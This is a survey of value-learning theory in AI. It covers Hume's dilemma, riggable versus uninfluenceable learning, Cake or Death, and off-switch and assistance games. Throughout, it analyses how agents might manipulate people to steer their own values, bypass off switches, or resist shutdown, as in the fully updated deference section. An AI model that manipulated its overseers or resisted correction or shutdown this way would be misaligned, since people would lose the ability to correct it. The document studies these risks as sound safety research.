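A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal serves another goal. A chess program can learn to value its queen because keeping the queen helps it win. Petersen asks what could guide an agent in learning its final goal, as winning guides the chess program. If the agent changes its final goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, then meeting that standard was already its real final goal. If the agent has no such reason, the change is arbitrary and does not count as learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume's view that beliefs cannot change goals without some other goal already in place.

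Bostrom accepts the first half of the dilemma for value learners. Their final goal is always to satisfy the criterion, and learning changes only their beliefs about it. This fits the formalism, in which V stays fixed. Petersen is willing to say that such an agent learns a final value, because people do something similar. At the end of *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge values good cheer over money. We could say that he has a new final goal, or that he always wanted happiness and now has a better idea of what that is. According to specificationism, some practical reasoning makes a vague end more definite, and there is no sharp line between this and finding means to a fixed end.

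Petersen goes further and suggests that an agent could adjust its beliefs and goals to fit one another, with none of them immune to revision. In 2016 he described this standard of coherence as too formal to count as a goal. By 2020 he called maximal coherence the agent's "true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal", which concedes Hume's point about the standard but still allows every more definite goal to change. A value learner does not have this freedom because it protects its criterion.

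Coherent goals can still be terrible. Petersen acknowledges the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. Petersen proposes giving the agent several simple goals that together point to a complex one, as hunger, affection and other drives might together point a person towards happiness. An agent would find it harder to fake success on many signals at once than on one.

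The agent would then have to trade off these goals. Petersen's example is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between posts at Harvard and Columbia. In Petersen's invented scores, Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. Harvard wins 67 to 61 if the weights are 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins 69 to 61 if they are 3, 3 and 4. Petersen thinks that some weightings really are better than others, and that this is why people agonise over such choices. Coherence alone does not determine which weightings are better, so the designers would still have to supply a standard for choosing them.

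## Can the agent steer what it learns to value?

A value learner that gathers evidence by acting may be able to choose which evidence it finds. In a footnote to *Learning What to Value*, Dewey argues that this is not a problem, because an agent that obeys the axioms of probability cannot purposefully shift the probability of any utility function. The claim resembles a fact about ordinary evidence. If you expect a test to make you more confident of a diagnosis, you should already be more confident, so your average confidence after the test should equal your confidence before it.

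For a value learner, the axioms guarantee this balance separately for each action a:

Σ_h P(h | a) × P(U | h) = P(U | a)

The left side averages the probability of U over everything that might happen after a. The axioms do not require P(U | a) to be the same for every action, so P(U | h) can be a valid distribution for every history and its average can still depend on what the agent does.

Suppose a household robot has two owners, Ann and Bob, and its designers have told it to treat either owner's answer as decisive. Ann would choose "clean" with probability 0.9 and Bob with probability 0.1. The robot can score 10 if "clean" is right and 2 if "quiet" is right. By Dewey's rule, asking Ann is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and asking Bob is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The robot asks Ann because her likely answer lets it score higher, not because she knows better. If we add 10 to every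 score under "quiet", asking Bob becomes worth 11.8 and asking Ann 10.2, so the robot asks Bob instead.

Dewey's claim does hold if the designers start with a prior over utility functions that the agent's actions cannot affect, and update it by Bayes' rule. If the prior probability of "clean" is 0.5 and Ann says "clean" 90% of the time, her answer can raise that probability to at most 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. But the value learner's formula allows any P(U | h), including one that raises the probability to 1.

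Choosing whom to ask is a mild form of steering. Armstrong adds that an agent could time its questions for when people are tired, or phrase them ambiguously. People also respond differently to diverting a train onto one person than to pushing someone in front of it, so an agent that generalises from simple cases could ask about whichever case gets the answer it wants. More drastically, it could threaten people or take over the channel that carries their answers.

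### Cake or Death with a predictable answer

In Armstrong's Cake or Death example, an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and is unsure which is right. If it uses the faulty formula that judges later actions by present values, it avoids asking. Designers can easily build in this mistake by accident. Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, describes a simple method in which a system infers a reward function from a person's behaviour and then takes the action that maximises it. This method can go wrong when the system alternates between learning and acting, as it must to ask its users questions while it works.

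In the sophisticated version of the problem, Armstrong keeps the correct formula but lets the agent work out beforehand that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it does not ask, both functions keep a probability of 0.5, and it causes three deaths, worth an expected 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent therefore chooses not to ask.

| Situation | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
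|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
| Answer certain to be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| The same, but with three cakes or one death available | 3 | 1.5 |

In the last row, cakes are the easier option, and the agent would sacrifice up to 1.5 units of utility to hear somebody say "cake". In the last two rows, the agent knows what the answer will be but does not count that knowledge as evidence until somebody answers.

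### Conservation of expected ethics

To prevent this, Armstrong requires that for every candidate U and every action a,

expected value of P(C(U)) after a = P(C(U)) now

where C(U) is the claim that U is the right utility function. He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". It allows the agent to learn. An answer that is equally likely to be "cake" or "death" moves the probability of the cake function to 1 or 0, and the average is still 0.5. But an agent that is certain to hear "cake" must already believe that cake is right.

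This condition is still too weak, because an agent can also learn statements that mix facts and values. Suppose the agent can make either three units of whichever is easier, cake or death, or one unit of the harder one, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Without moral guidance it makes the easier one, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks a reliable source, it will be told that the harder one is right. It would then make one unit of the right thing, worth 1, so it prefers not to ask. Yet cake and death are still equally likely to be right on average, so the agent satisfies the condition.

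Armstrong therefore requires the balance to hold given any fact f:

expected value of P(C(U) | f) after a = P(C(U) | f) now

If deaths are easy to cause, the agent would learn by asking that death is wrong. Under the stricter condition, it must already believe that death is wrong if deaths are easy, even if it doesn't ask. It chooses the harder option either way, so it gains nothing by not asking.

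An agent that satisfies this condition and uses the correct formula has no reason to avoid learning about its values when learning requires no sacrifice. It wants to learn about them only to make better decisions. Armstrong thinks designers may want to add a separate desire to learn, at least early on, but the agent would then no longer be neutral about learning. For example, an agent that likes being sure of its values might avoid somebody who is likely to contradict what it has heard so far.

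He also doubts that anyone knows how to build the agent. Designers might start with rough probabilities for facts and values and adjust them until all the equations hold, but he does not know whether this works in general or whether a few extreme values could distort the result. He adds that the condition may be too strong to be useful, in which case designers would have to restrict the facts it covers.

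### Compensating the agent for a change of values

Armstrong also proposes a rougher design that needs no probabilities for the utility functions. The agent maximises one function, U_1, until a signal tells it to switch to another, U_2. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. When the switch happens, the agent's utility function becomes

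U_2 − E(U_2 | switch happens) + E(U_1 | switch blocked)

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. E stands for an expected value, and the two expectations are fixed numbers by the time the agent acts on U_2.

Suppose a signal would switch a robot's utility function from U_1 to U_2. The robot expects to score 8 under U_1 if the signal is blocked and 3 under U_2 if it gets through. After the switch, its utility is U_2 − 3 + 8, which it expects to equal 8. If it persuaded its owners to send U_3 instead, under which it expects to score 20, its utility would be U_3 − 20 + 8, which it also expects to equal 8. The robot therefore gains nothing by blocking the switch, hastening it or influencing what it switches to. Armstrong proves that the agent acts as a pure U_1 maximiser before the switch and a pure U_2 maximiser afterwards. He calls this value-change indifference.

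The design requires the agent to plan as if the signal will be blocked. Suppose a job is worth 1 under U_1 if the robot does it today and 2 if it does it tomorrow. The robot will wait, even if it knows that it will switch to U_2 overnight and never do the job. It would also destroy something of great value under U_2 for a tiny gain under U_1 today. Armstrong accepts this as a necessary result of indifference but acknowledges that it may be undesirable.

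An indifferent agent also has no reason to seek out better values or to maintain the equipment that updates its values, and it might build other agents without such equipment. The calculation needs finite expected utilities, so Armstrong assumes that the utility functions, or what the agent can achieve under them, are bounded. Compensation removes the incentive to steer, but the designers must still ensure that the signals lead to good values.

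### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) treats these cases as instances of a general problem. Its agent learns its values and acts on them in the same lifetime. A learning process is any rule that gives a distribution P(U | h) for every complete history h, and the agent values its policies by Dewey's rule. Each of the paper's reward functions assigns a number to a complete history, so it is a utility function in the sense used here.

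A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the expected result of learning. Each history leads to an average function,

Σ_U P(U | h) × U

and the expectation of this average must be the same for every policy, starting from any point the agent might reach. Otherwise the process is riggable. An agent with an unriggable process may still choose how much it learns. It can look at a coin or leave it covered, but it cannot decide which way the coin lands.

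A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent learns about values only by learning which environment it is in. If q is a candidate environment, there must be probabilities P(U | q) such that, for every complete history,

P(U | h) = Σ_q P(U | q) × P(q | h)

A possible world w includes the agent's actions, whereas an environment determines only how the world would respond to any action. Because the value learner's rule is written in terms of worlds, it allows P(C(U) | w) to depend on what the agent does, so the rule alone doesn't prevent the agent from steering what it learns to value.

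Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Whether the process is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" if it asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if it asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
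| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the middle row, the child cannot change the odds, but its choice of parent still matters when the parents disagree. If whichever parent it asks is to determine which career is right, then in an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", both answers must be right. They cannot both be, so no probabilities P(U | q) fit.

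An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of the paper's examples, an agent plays chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Normally it wants its own side to win, but before the toss it can switch to wanting the other side to win. White's victory is the goal with probability 1/2 whether or not the agent switches, so the process is unriggable. The agent switches anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Armstrong's stricter condition from 2015 excludes this case, because if the coin assigns the agent white, switching changes the probability that white's victory is the goal from 1 to 0.

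### How close are the two conditions?

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The paper also proves a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there are a larger set of environments, a prior over them and an uninfluenceable process that together give the same predictions of percepts and the same average function after every history. An agent therefore has the same optimal policies under both processes.

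The paper shows how this works for the middle row of the table. Let B be the banker function and D the doctor function. In the new process, the right function is

- (3/2)B − (1/2)D if both parents would say "banker",
- (3/2)D − (1/2)B if both would say "doctor", and
- the average of B and D if they would disagree.

After the mother says "banker", the child thinks the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of (3/2)B − (1/2)D and (1/2)B + (1/2)D is B, as in the original process.

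The equivalence provides limited reassurance because a function such as (3/2)B − (1/2)D was never among the candidates, and it assigns negative value to success as a doctor. For the chess agent, we would also have to treat the coin toss after a reversal and the toss without one as separate facts. The theorem shows that we can describe the agent's behaviour as learning about its environment, but not that the agent learns what its designers intended.

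### A choice that is worse under every candidate

A riggable process can lead the agent to choose an action that every candidate utility function ranks below an available alternative. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1, but asking the mother reduces utility by 1 under both.

| Action | Score under the banker function | Score under the doctor function | Function the child learns | Value by Dewey's rule |
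|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both functions, but the child asks the mother. Dewey's rule scores each action by the function the child will have learned after taking it, so it compares the 9 with the 1.

A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes a case where the same flaw defeats a safeguard. The designers choose the candidate utility functions so that asking a person before giving them heroin scores higher under every candidate than giving it without asking. If the agent gives the heroin without asking, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns a function that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. The agent therefore expects 5 from giving and 1 from asking, so it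 gives the heroin without asking.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice when it follows its optimal policy. For any riggable process, we can keep the learning rule and replace the candidate functions, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the optimal policy does make such a choice. An agent with a riggable process may therefore behave well with one set of candidates and badly with another, so a test that reveals no trouble does not show that the process is safe.

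### Learning what people would have said

The paper's remedy is to base learning on what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise whatever utility function somebody will write and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that function itself. If we instead tell it to maximise the function somebody would have put there had we never switched it on, writing its own function gives it no information about which one to maximise.

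In symbols, if π is the default policy, the probability that U is right in environment q becomes

P(U | q) = Σ_h P(h | π, q) × P(U | h)

The right side does not depend on what the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable, whichever learning process we started with.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The banker function gives 10 for the money, the doctor function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and every turn costs 0.1. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. One agent accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and stays undecided if it asks neither. The other learns what the mother would say, because its default policy is to walk to her. The researchers also treated the mother's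 answer as correct. The table gives the values of the best policies, which the agents learned over 1,000 runs of each set-up.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Its correct score | Score of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
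| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could have predicted. The second row repeats the sophisticated Cake or Death problem, because asking would commit the agent to the function that yields less utility. In the third row, the agent goes to the father because he is nearer, and learns the wrong utility function whenever the parents disagree.

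The experiment confirms the algebra in a world where the agent needs to learn only a few facts and the researchers define what is correct. In a real household, the designers would have to choose a default policy, and the agent would have to estimate what the owners would have said under it. That estimate becomes harder as the agent changes the owners' lives more. The paper also points out that the designers would have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent".

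Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, since the agent can influence those people. Designers can avoid this with an uninfluenceable process, but they must get it right beforehand. The paper leaves open whether a process could be almost unriggable but easier to specify and correct.

Shortcuts in the learning process can bring the problem back. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's informal introduction to the paper, describes an agent that meets two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. Once it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, it must accept that guard's answer about what people want. Suppose it is 98% sure, expects the answer "cake" and would find "death" easier to satisfy. It then has a reason to stop investigating, or to get control of the guard before it reaches 99%. Rounding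 99% up to certainty, a seemingly harmless approximation, makes the process riggable.

### Does an uninfluenceable process protect the teacher?

A commenter on that introduction argues that "unriggable" is the wrong name for the mathematical property. Suppose one candidate function measures how much the human teacher smiles, and the agent cannot alter that function's probability. The process is unriggable, but the agent still has a strong reason to drug the teacher into smiling. The commenter suggests modelling the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment and removing the agent's incentive to control that state of mind.

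The example is sound, but the problem comes from the candidate utility function. An agent certain from the start that only smiles matter would also use the drug. Conditions on learning can stop an agent from manipulating people to change its goal, but not from manipulating them to achieve it.

The commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if the agent really can influence what people value, a prior that denies this may contain strange beliefs about the world and lead to unsafe or wasteful results. Even an honest question can lead people to form a preference they did not have before. An uninfluenceable process has to treat the right utility function as determined by facts that the agent's actions do not change, but for some preferences such facts may not exist yet.

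More recent proposals have the same problem. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* discusses a suggestion that a neural network should compute an agent's reward from its interactions with both its user and its environment. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and steps. If the agent can predict how the user's responses will change this reward function, and plans to maximise the reward it will receive after the change, it has a reason to seek responses that make reward easier to earn. An agent that cannot predict this, or that judges its plans only by the current reward function, lacks that particular reason.

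### Is rigging a fault in the agent?

Rigging is rational by the agent's own standard, because a value learner behaves like an agent whose fixed utility function is V, the weighted average of its candidate utility functions, and rigging maximises V. Armstrong and colleagues note that one cannot tell from V alone whether the learning process is riggable, so they judge the process rather than the behaviour.

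Armstrong's *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* describes an agent that knows an operation would help a patient but may operate only with the patient's consent, so it tries to persuade the patient to agree. The agent is rigging its learning if we describe consent as evidence about what the patient values, but it is pursuing a reasonable fixed goal if we describe consent as part of what makes an operation good. The behaviour is the same, and whether it is acceptable depends on which methods of persuasion are legitimate.

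Rohin Shah argues in that exchange that rigging is not a concern in an assistance game. The human's utility function is fixed before the game begins, so the best policy treats everything the human does as evidence about it and cannot rig the learning relative to the game's prior. Armstrong agrees when the prior is about things the agent cannot influence. He warns that "50-50 on cake and death, then update on what the programmer says" looks like such a prior but can be rigged. Shah does not claim that writing down an assistance game makes a machine safe.

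Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, had already criticised assistance games on similar grounds. One objection was that he had chosen an unnatural model, and that designers would normally treat a person's words as effects of existing preferences. Doing so restores the balance that Dewey's footnote assumed, but the designers then have to specify how preferences cause words, and a wrong specification can produce much the same behaviour as rigging.

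Suppose people normally refuse heroin when asked, but ask for more once somebody has given it to them. If the agent assumes that people know their own utility functions and report them honestly, it has to find a function that fits both facts. One such function makes heroin bad for people the agent asks first and good for people it forces to take the drug. An agent that gives this function enough weight will use force, without any part of the agent having deceived another. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* contains a dispute over whether to call this rigging or honest learning from a false model. The distinction affects the remedy, because making the learning process uninfluenceable would not correct a false model of people.

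If the example is strawberries instead of heroin, the same pattern of answers may be harmless. Someone who now feels sick at the thought of strawberries might come to love them after a few tries, and most of us would let an agent gently argue for trying one. We also would not want it to forbid people to develop new tastes. Armstrong concludes that the designers have to supply the judgment that separates persuasion from force, since a very capable agent might find the two almost equally easy.

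## Does uncertainty make an agent ask first and accept being switched off?

An agent that cannot influence what it learns about values has no reason to steer people's answers, but it may still act without asking. Whether it asks depends on how much it expects the answer to improve its decision. The same calculation determines whether it lets people switch it off.

### When is a question worth asking?

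Suppose a household robot thinks there is a 0.7 chance that its owners want it to vacuum this evening. Vacuuming scores 10 if they do and −10 if they don't, and staying idle scores 0. Vacuuming without asking has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the robot asks first and gets a true answer, it vacuums only when the owners want it to, so its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

Free information never lowers expected utility for an agent like this. If y is the answer and V is the agent's utility function, then

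Σ_y P(y) × max_a E(V | y, a) ≥ max_a E(V | a)

On the left, the agent chooses its action after hearing the answer, and on the right it chooses without asking. The inequality holds because the agent could ask, ignore the answer and take a*, the best action without asking. On average, this is worth exactly as much as taking a* without asking, and choosing the best action for each answer is worth at least as much.

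The averaging step works only if the agent updates by Bayes' rule and asking does not change which values are right. An agent that can rig its learning may therefore avoid a free question, as in the sophisticated version of Cake or Death.

If asking itself reduces utility, the robot should ask only when that reduction is smaller than the gain from asking, which is 3 here. If the robot were 95% sure that the owners wanted it to vacuum, the gain would be only 0.5. The gain is also smaller when the owners' answers are unreliable. With the original 0.7 chance and owners who answer correctly 80% of the time, asking gives an expected utility of 5, a gain of 1. If they were right only 65% of the time, the robot would vacuum whatever they said, so it would gain nothing by asking.

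### Assistance games

An assistance game models the person the agent learns from as a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot share one utility function U. The human knows U, and the robot starts with a prior over candidates. In each cycle, both observe the state of the world and choose an action, and then each sees the other's action. The robot tries to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them, so if it learns that somebody wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for that person and not for itself.

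If we hold the human's policy fixed, the robot is a value learner whose value criterion is whatever utility function the human has. But the human can also choose actions for what they teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. Suppose also that the robot expects her to act as if she were alone, and that it initially considers every division of value between paperclips and staples equally likely. After seeing two paperclips, it would estimate a paperclip's value at 0.75 and make 90 more, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 but shows that she is nearly indifferent between them. A robot that interprets this correctly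 makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's best policy depends only on the state of the world and the robot's current belief about U. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), computing that policy still takes too long for the robot to do while it works.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a very small assistance game to study when an agent would let a person switch it off. The agent is considering an action whose utility U the human knows and the agent does not. It has three options:

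- It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth E(U).
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so deferring is worth E(max(U, 0)). In every case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both averages:

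E(max(U, 0)) ≥ max(E(U), 0)

The value-of-information result applies here too, because the human's decision tells the agent about U. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting has expected utility 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off has utility 0. Deferring to the human has expected utility 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

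Deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even an agent that is 99% sure of the +10 expects 9.9 from deferring and 9.7 from acting. But this agent would bypass the switch if waiting for the human reduced its expected utility by more than 0.2.

The agent must also treat the human's decision as evidence about U. If the switch stopped the agent with probability p whatever U is, deferring would be worth (1 − p) × E(U), which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. The agent must also already be trying to maximise the human's utility, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls "a difficult open problem".

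### When the human makes mistakes

Deferring is less valuable when the human sometimes presses the switch for no good reason or fails to press it when she should. In the table, U is again +10 or −20, and the last column assumes she is equally likely to make either mistake.

| Probability that U is +10 | Act | Defer to a rational human | Deferring is best if she errs less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
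| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

An agent that is certain of U defers only to a human who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the agent is sometimes right to ignore the human. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult should not offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child's judgment is poor.

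They also derive a formula for a noisily rational human. Suppose the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let π(U) be the probability that the human allows the action. The advantage of deferring over the agent's next best option is

σ² × E(π′(U)) − |μ| × P(the human overrides the agent's best guess)

where π′ is the slope of π. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision responds to U. The second is what the agent would lose if the human's overrides had nothing to do with U.

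Designers could strengthen the incentive to defer by making the agent less certain than its evidence warrants, but in the paper's simulations this extra uncertainty reduced the value the agent produced. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian update.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that an agent may ignore a shutdown command from someone who is likely to be wrong. The toddler example suggests it is a feature, but the agent uses its own model of people and values to judge who is likely to be wrong, and that model may be wrong too.

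### When the agent's candidates are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the programmers make a mistake. An agent can take a risky action or a safe one that scores 1. Two candidate utility functions are equally likely to be right, and the risky action scores 2 under one and −50 under the other. There is a 0.1 probability that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the agent's version of the second candidate gives the risky action 54. The agent does not consider that its code might contain such an error.

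After the agent takes the risky action, but before the damage occurs, the human can tell it to shut down, which scores 0. The faulty agent's two candidates give scores of 2 and 54 for continuing, so it continues whichever one it believes. The command can change the agent's probabilities for the candidates, but not the scores they give. In 5% of cases, the agent has the faulty code and the second candidate is right, so the human scores −50. These cases lower the average by 2.5. The other 95% score at most 2 each and so raise it by at most 1.9, which means no human strategy gives a positive average.

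The programmers could instead hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown command. The human could then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average, but it stops working if the faulty agent can avoid the point where the human gives the command.

Carey also tries rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound agent shut itself down. A reward equal to what the agent would otherwise expect from that point on works only if avoiding the switch leaves the agent worse off. If avoiding the switch brings even a trivial gain, the agent avoids it.

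Another remedy is to have the agent follow orders for a trial period and trust its model of the human only if the model predicts those orders well. Carey replies that an agent that cannot tell two actions apart may predict the orders perfectly and still always carry out the worse action. Such an agent would never shut down when shutting down is the better of the two.

The example shows that the off-switch result does not protect against the errors for which designers most want an off switch. The 10% error rate is an assumption, so the example does not show how often such failures would happen. Carey recommends that shutdown depend on a small module that people can verify separately. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe an agent with no incentive to remove the module, but does not construct one.

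### When each side knows something different

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an agent has code for deleting some of a person's files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

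| Score if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always defers, the person should stop it on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and allow it on version 2.0, where it averages 2, for an overall average of 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the agent runs legacy code at once and defers only when the code is modern. When it defers, she still stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. So even an agent that shares the utility function of a perfectly rational person sometimes acts without consulting her.

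If the agent could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2, and the agent could always defer. But a smaller improvement in what she knows can make the agent defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, letting her see the whole version number instead of only its first digit raises the best average from 1 to 4/3, but the agent then defers for only one kind of code instead of both.

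In these examples, the person benefits when the agent bypasses her. But if she sees an agent disable its switch, she can't easily tell whether it is acting on useful private information or on a faulty utility function like the one in Carey's example. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who does not realise that being consulted tells her something about the code. Giving her more information can lower the average score, so the agent may have a reason to keep her less informed.

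*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the agent knows what the human observes and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

If the agent's observations tell the human nothing relevant that she does not already know, there is an optimal policy in which the agent always defers. At the other extreme, there is an optimal policy in which the agent never defers, because the human's observations tell it nothing new. An agent that keeps learning about a person's values moves towards this second case.

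### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into an objection to relying on uncertainty at all. Suppose an agent starts with three equally probable candidate utility functions, U_1, U_2 and U_3, and is acting mostly on U_1 when it sees its programmers approach the off switch. It concludes that U_1 is wrong, which leaves U_2 and U_3 with probability 0.5 each. To add some numbers, suppose the agent's best compromise scores 5 under both. People left to themselves would score 6 under whichever function is right, while an agent that knew the right function could score 10.

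| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Act on the compromise | 5 |
| Shut down and let people pursue their values | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which function is right, then act on it | 10 |

The agent is better than people at optimising any given function, but it resists shutdown only when the last option is available. Its learning need not be complete. If the agent expected to end up only 80% sure, and acting on the wrong function scored 0, avoiding shutdown would still be worth 8. Because the agent can foresee that it will learn, it has this reason to resist before it has learned anything.

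If designers made the agent believe that it cannot learn the right utility function by watching people, it would lose its reason to accept being switched off. It accepts this only because it expects people to act well according to the right function, and if they do, their behaviour is evidence of which function is right. Moreover, an agent whose uncertainty no observation can reduce acts on a fixed average of its candidate functions.

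The off-switch result does not contradict this, because in that game the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act.

Resistance does no harm if the agent learns the right function, since people then get 10 instead of 6. But all the available evidence might lead the agent to a wrong function. The programmers would then want to replace its prior or its value criterion, and the agent would protect both because they are part of V.

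### Can enough uncertainty remain?

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, disputes the objection in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell says that an agent becomes certain of a very bad utility function only if its prior gave all the better ones probability zero. With a broad prior, it would converge gradually and meanwhile act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. He adds that continuing to observe is itself an action that people might object to unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, so the agent has a reason to defer about that too.

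Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops investigating when it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It can foresee that point and protect itself until then. He also believes that any learning rule people now know how to state would end with an average utility function far from human values.

A broad prior avoids leaving out the right utility function, but it does not guarantee that the agent will find it. As Armstrong and Mindermann argued, very different utility functions can fit all of a person's behaviour. Russell's point about observation holds when the human's decision is the best way to discover a harm, but not when the agent expects to discover the harm some other way without risking shutdown.

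Russell also argues that the prior need not be perfect. If the agent maximised a slightly wrong function and people still got 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without the agent. That is true, but it counts a function as slightly wrong only if maximising it loses people little utility. A utility function that matches people's preferences in nearly all ordinary situations could still assign its highest value to an outcome they would hate.

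The article concludes that the disagreement is about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. The off-switch theorem cannot settle this because it takes the agent's prior as given. An uncertain agent has reason to defer while people know something relevant that it cannot learn more easily without them. How long it has this reason depends on its abilities and its prior.

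### Incomplete preferences

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that uncertainty is necessary but not enough. In their model of the assistance game, the human first sends the agent a set of her choices, and the agent learns her utility function from them. They prove that when she makes mistakes, the agent stays under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about that function instead of relying on a single best estimate.

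People cannot always rank two options. Suppose a person judges options by two standards, and option A scores 9.1 and 8.9 on them while option B scores 9.5 and 3.1. Neither is better on both. If the agent forces her to choose, she may pick A today and B tomorrow. An agent that assumes she has a single ranking will treat the reversal as a mistake, and it has less reason to defer to someone who makes more mistakes. The proposed remedy is to let her answer that the options are incomparable, and to have the agent learn several utility functions without merging them into one.

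This removes one false reason for distrusting people, but it does not answer the objection from fully updated deference, since an agent could learn both of her standards completely. For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues go further and propose giving obedience lexical priority, so that the agent compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. If obeying a shutdown command only added a fixed amount to utility, a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh it. But an agent that applied the lexical rule to expected values would sacrifice any amount of success at its task for a tiny reduction in the chance of disobeying. Its designers would also have to ensure that it could not reduce that chance by preventing the command.

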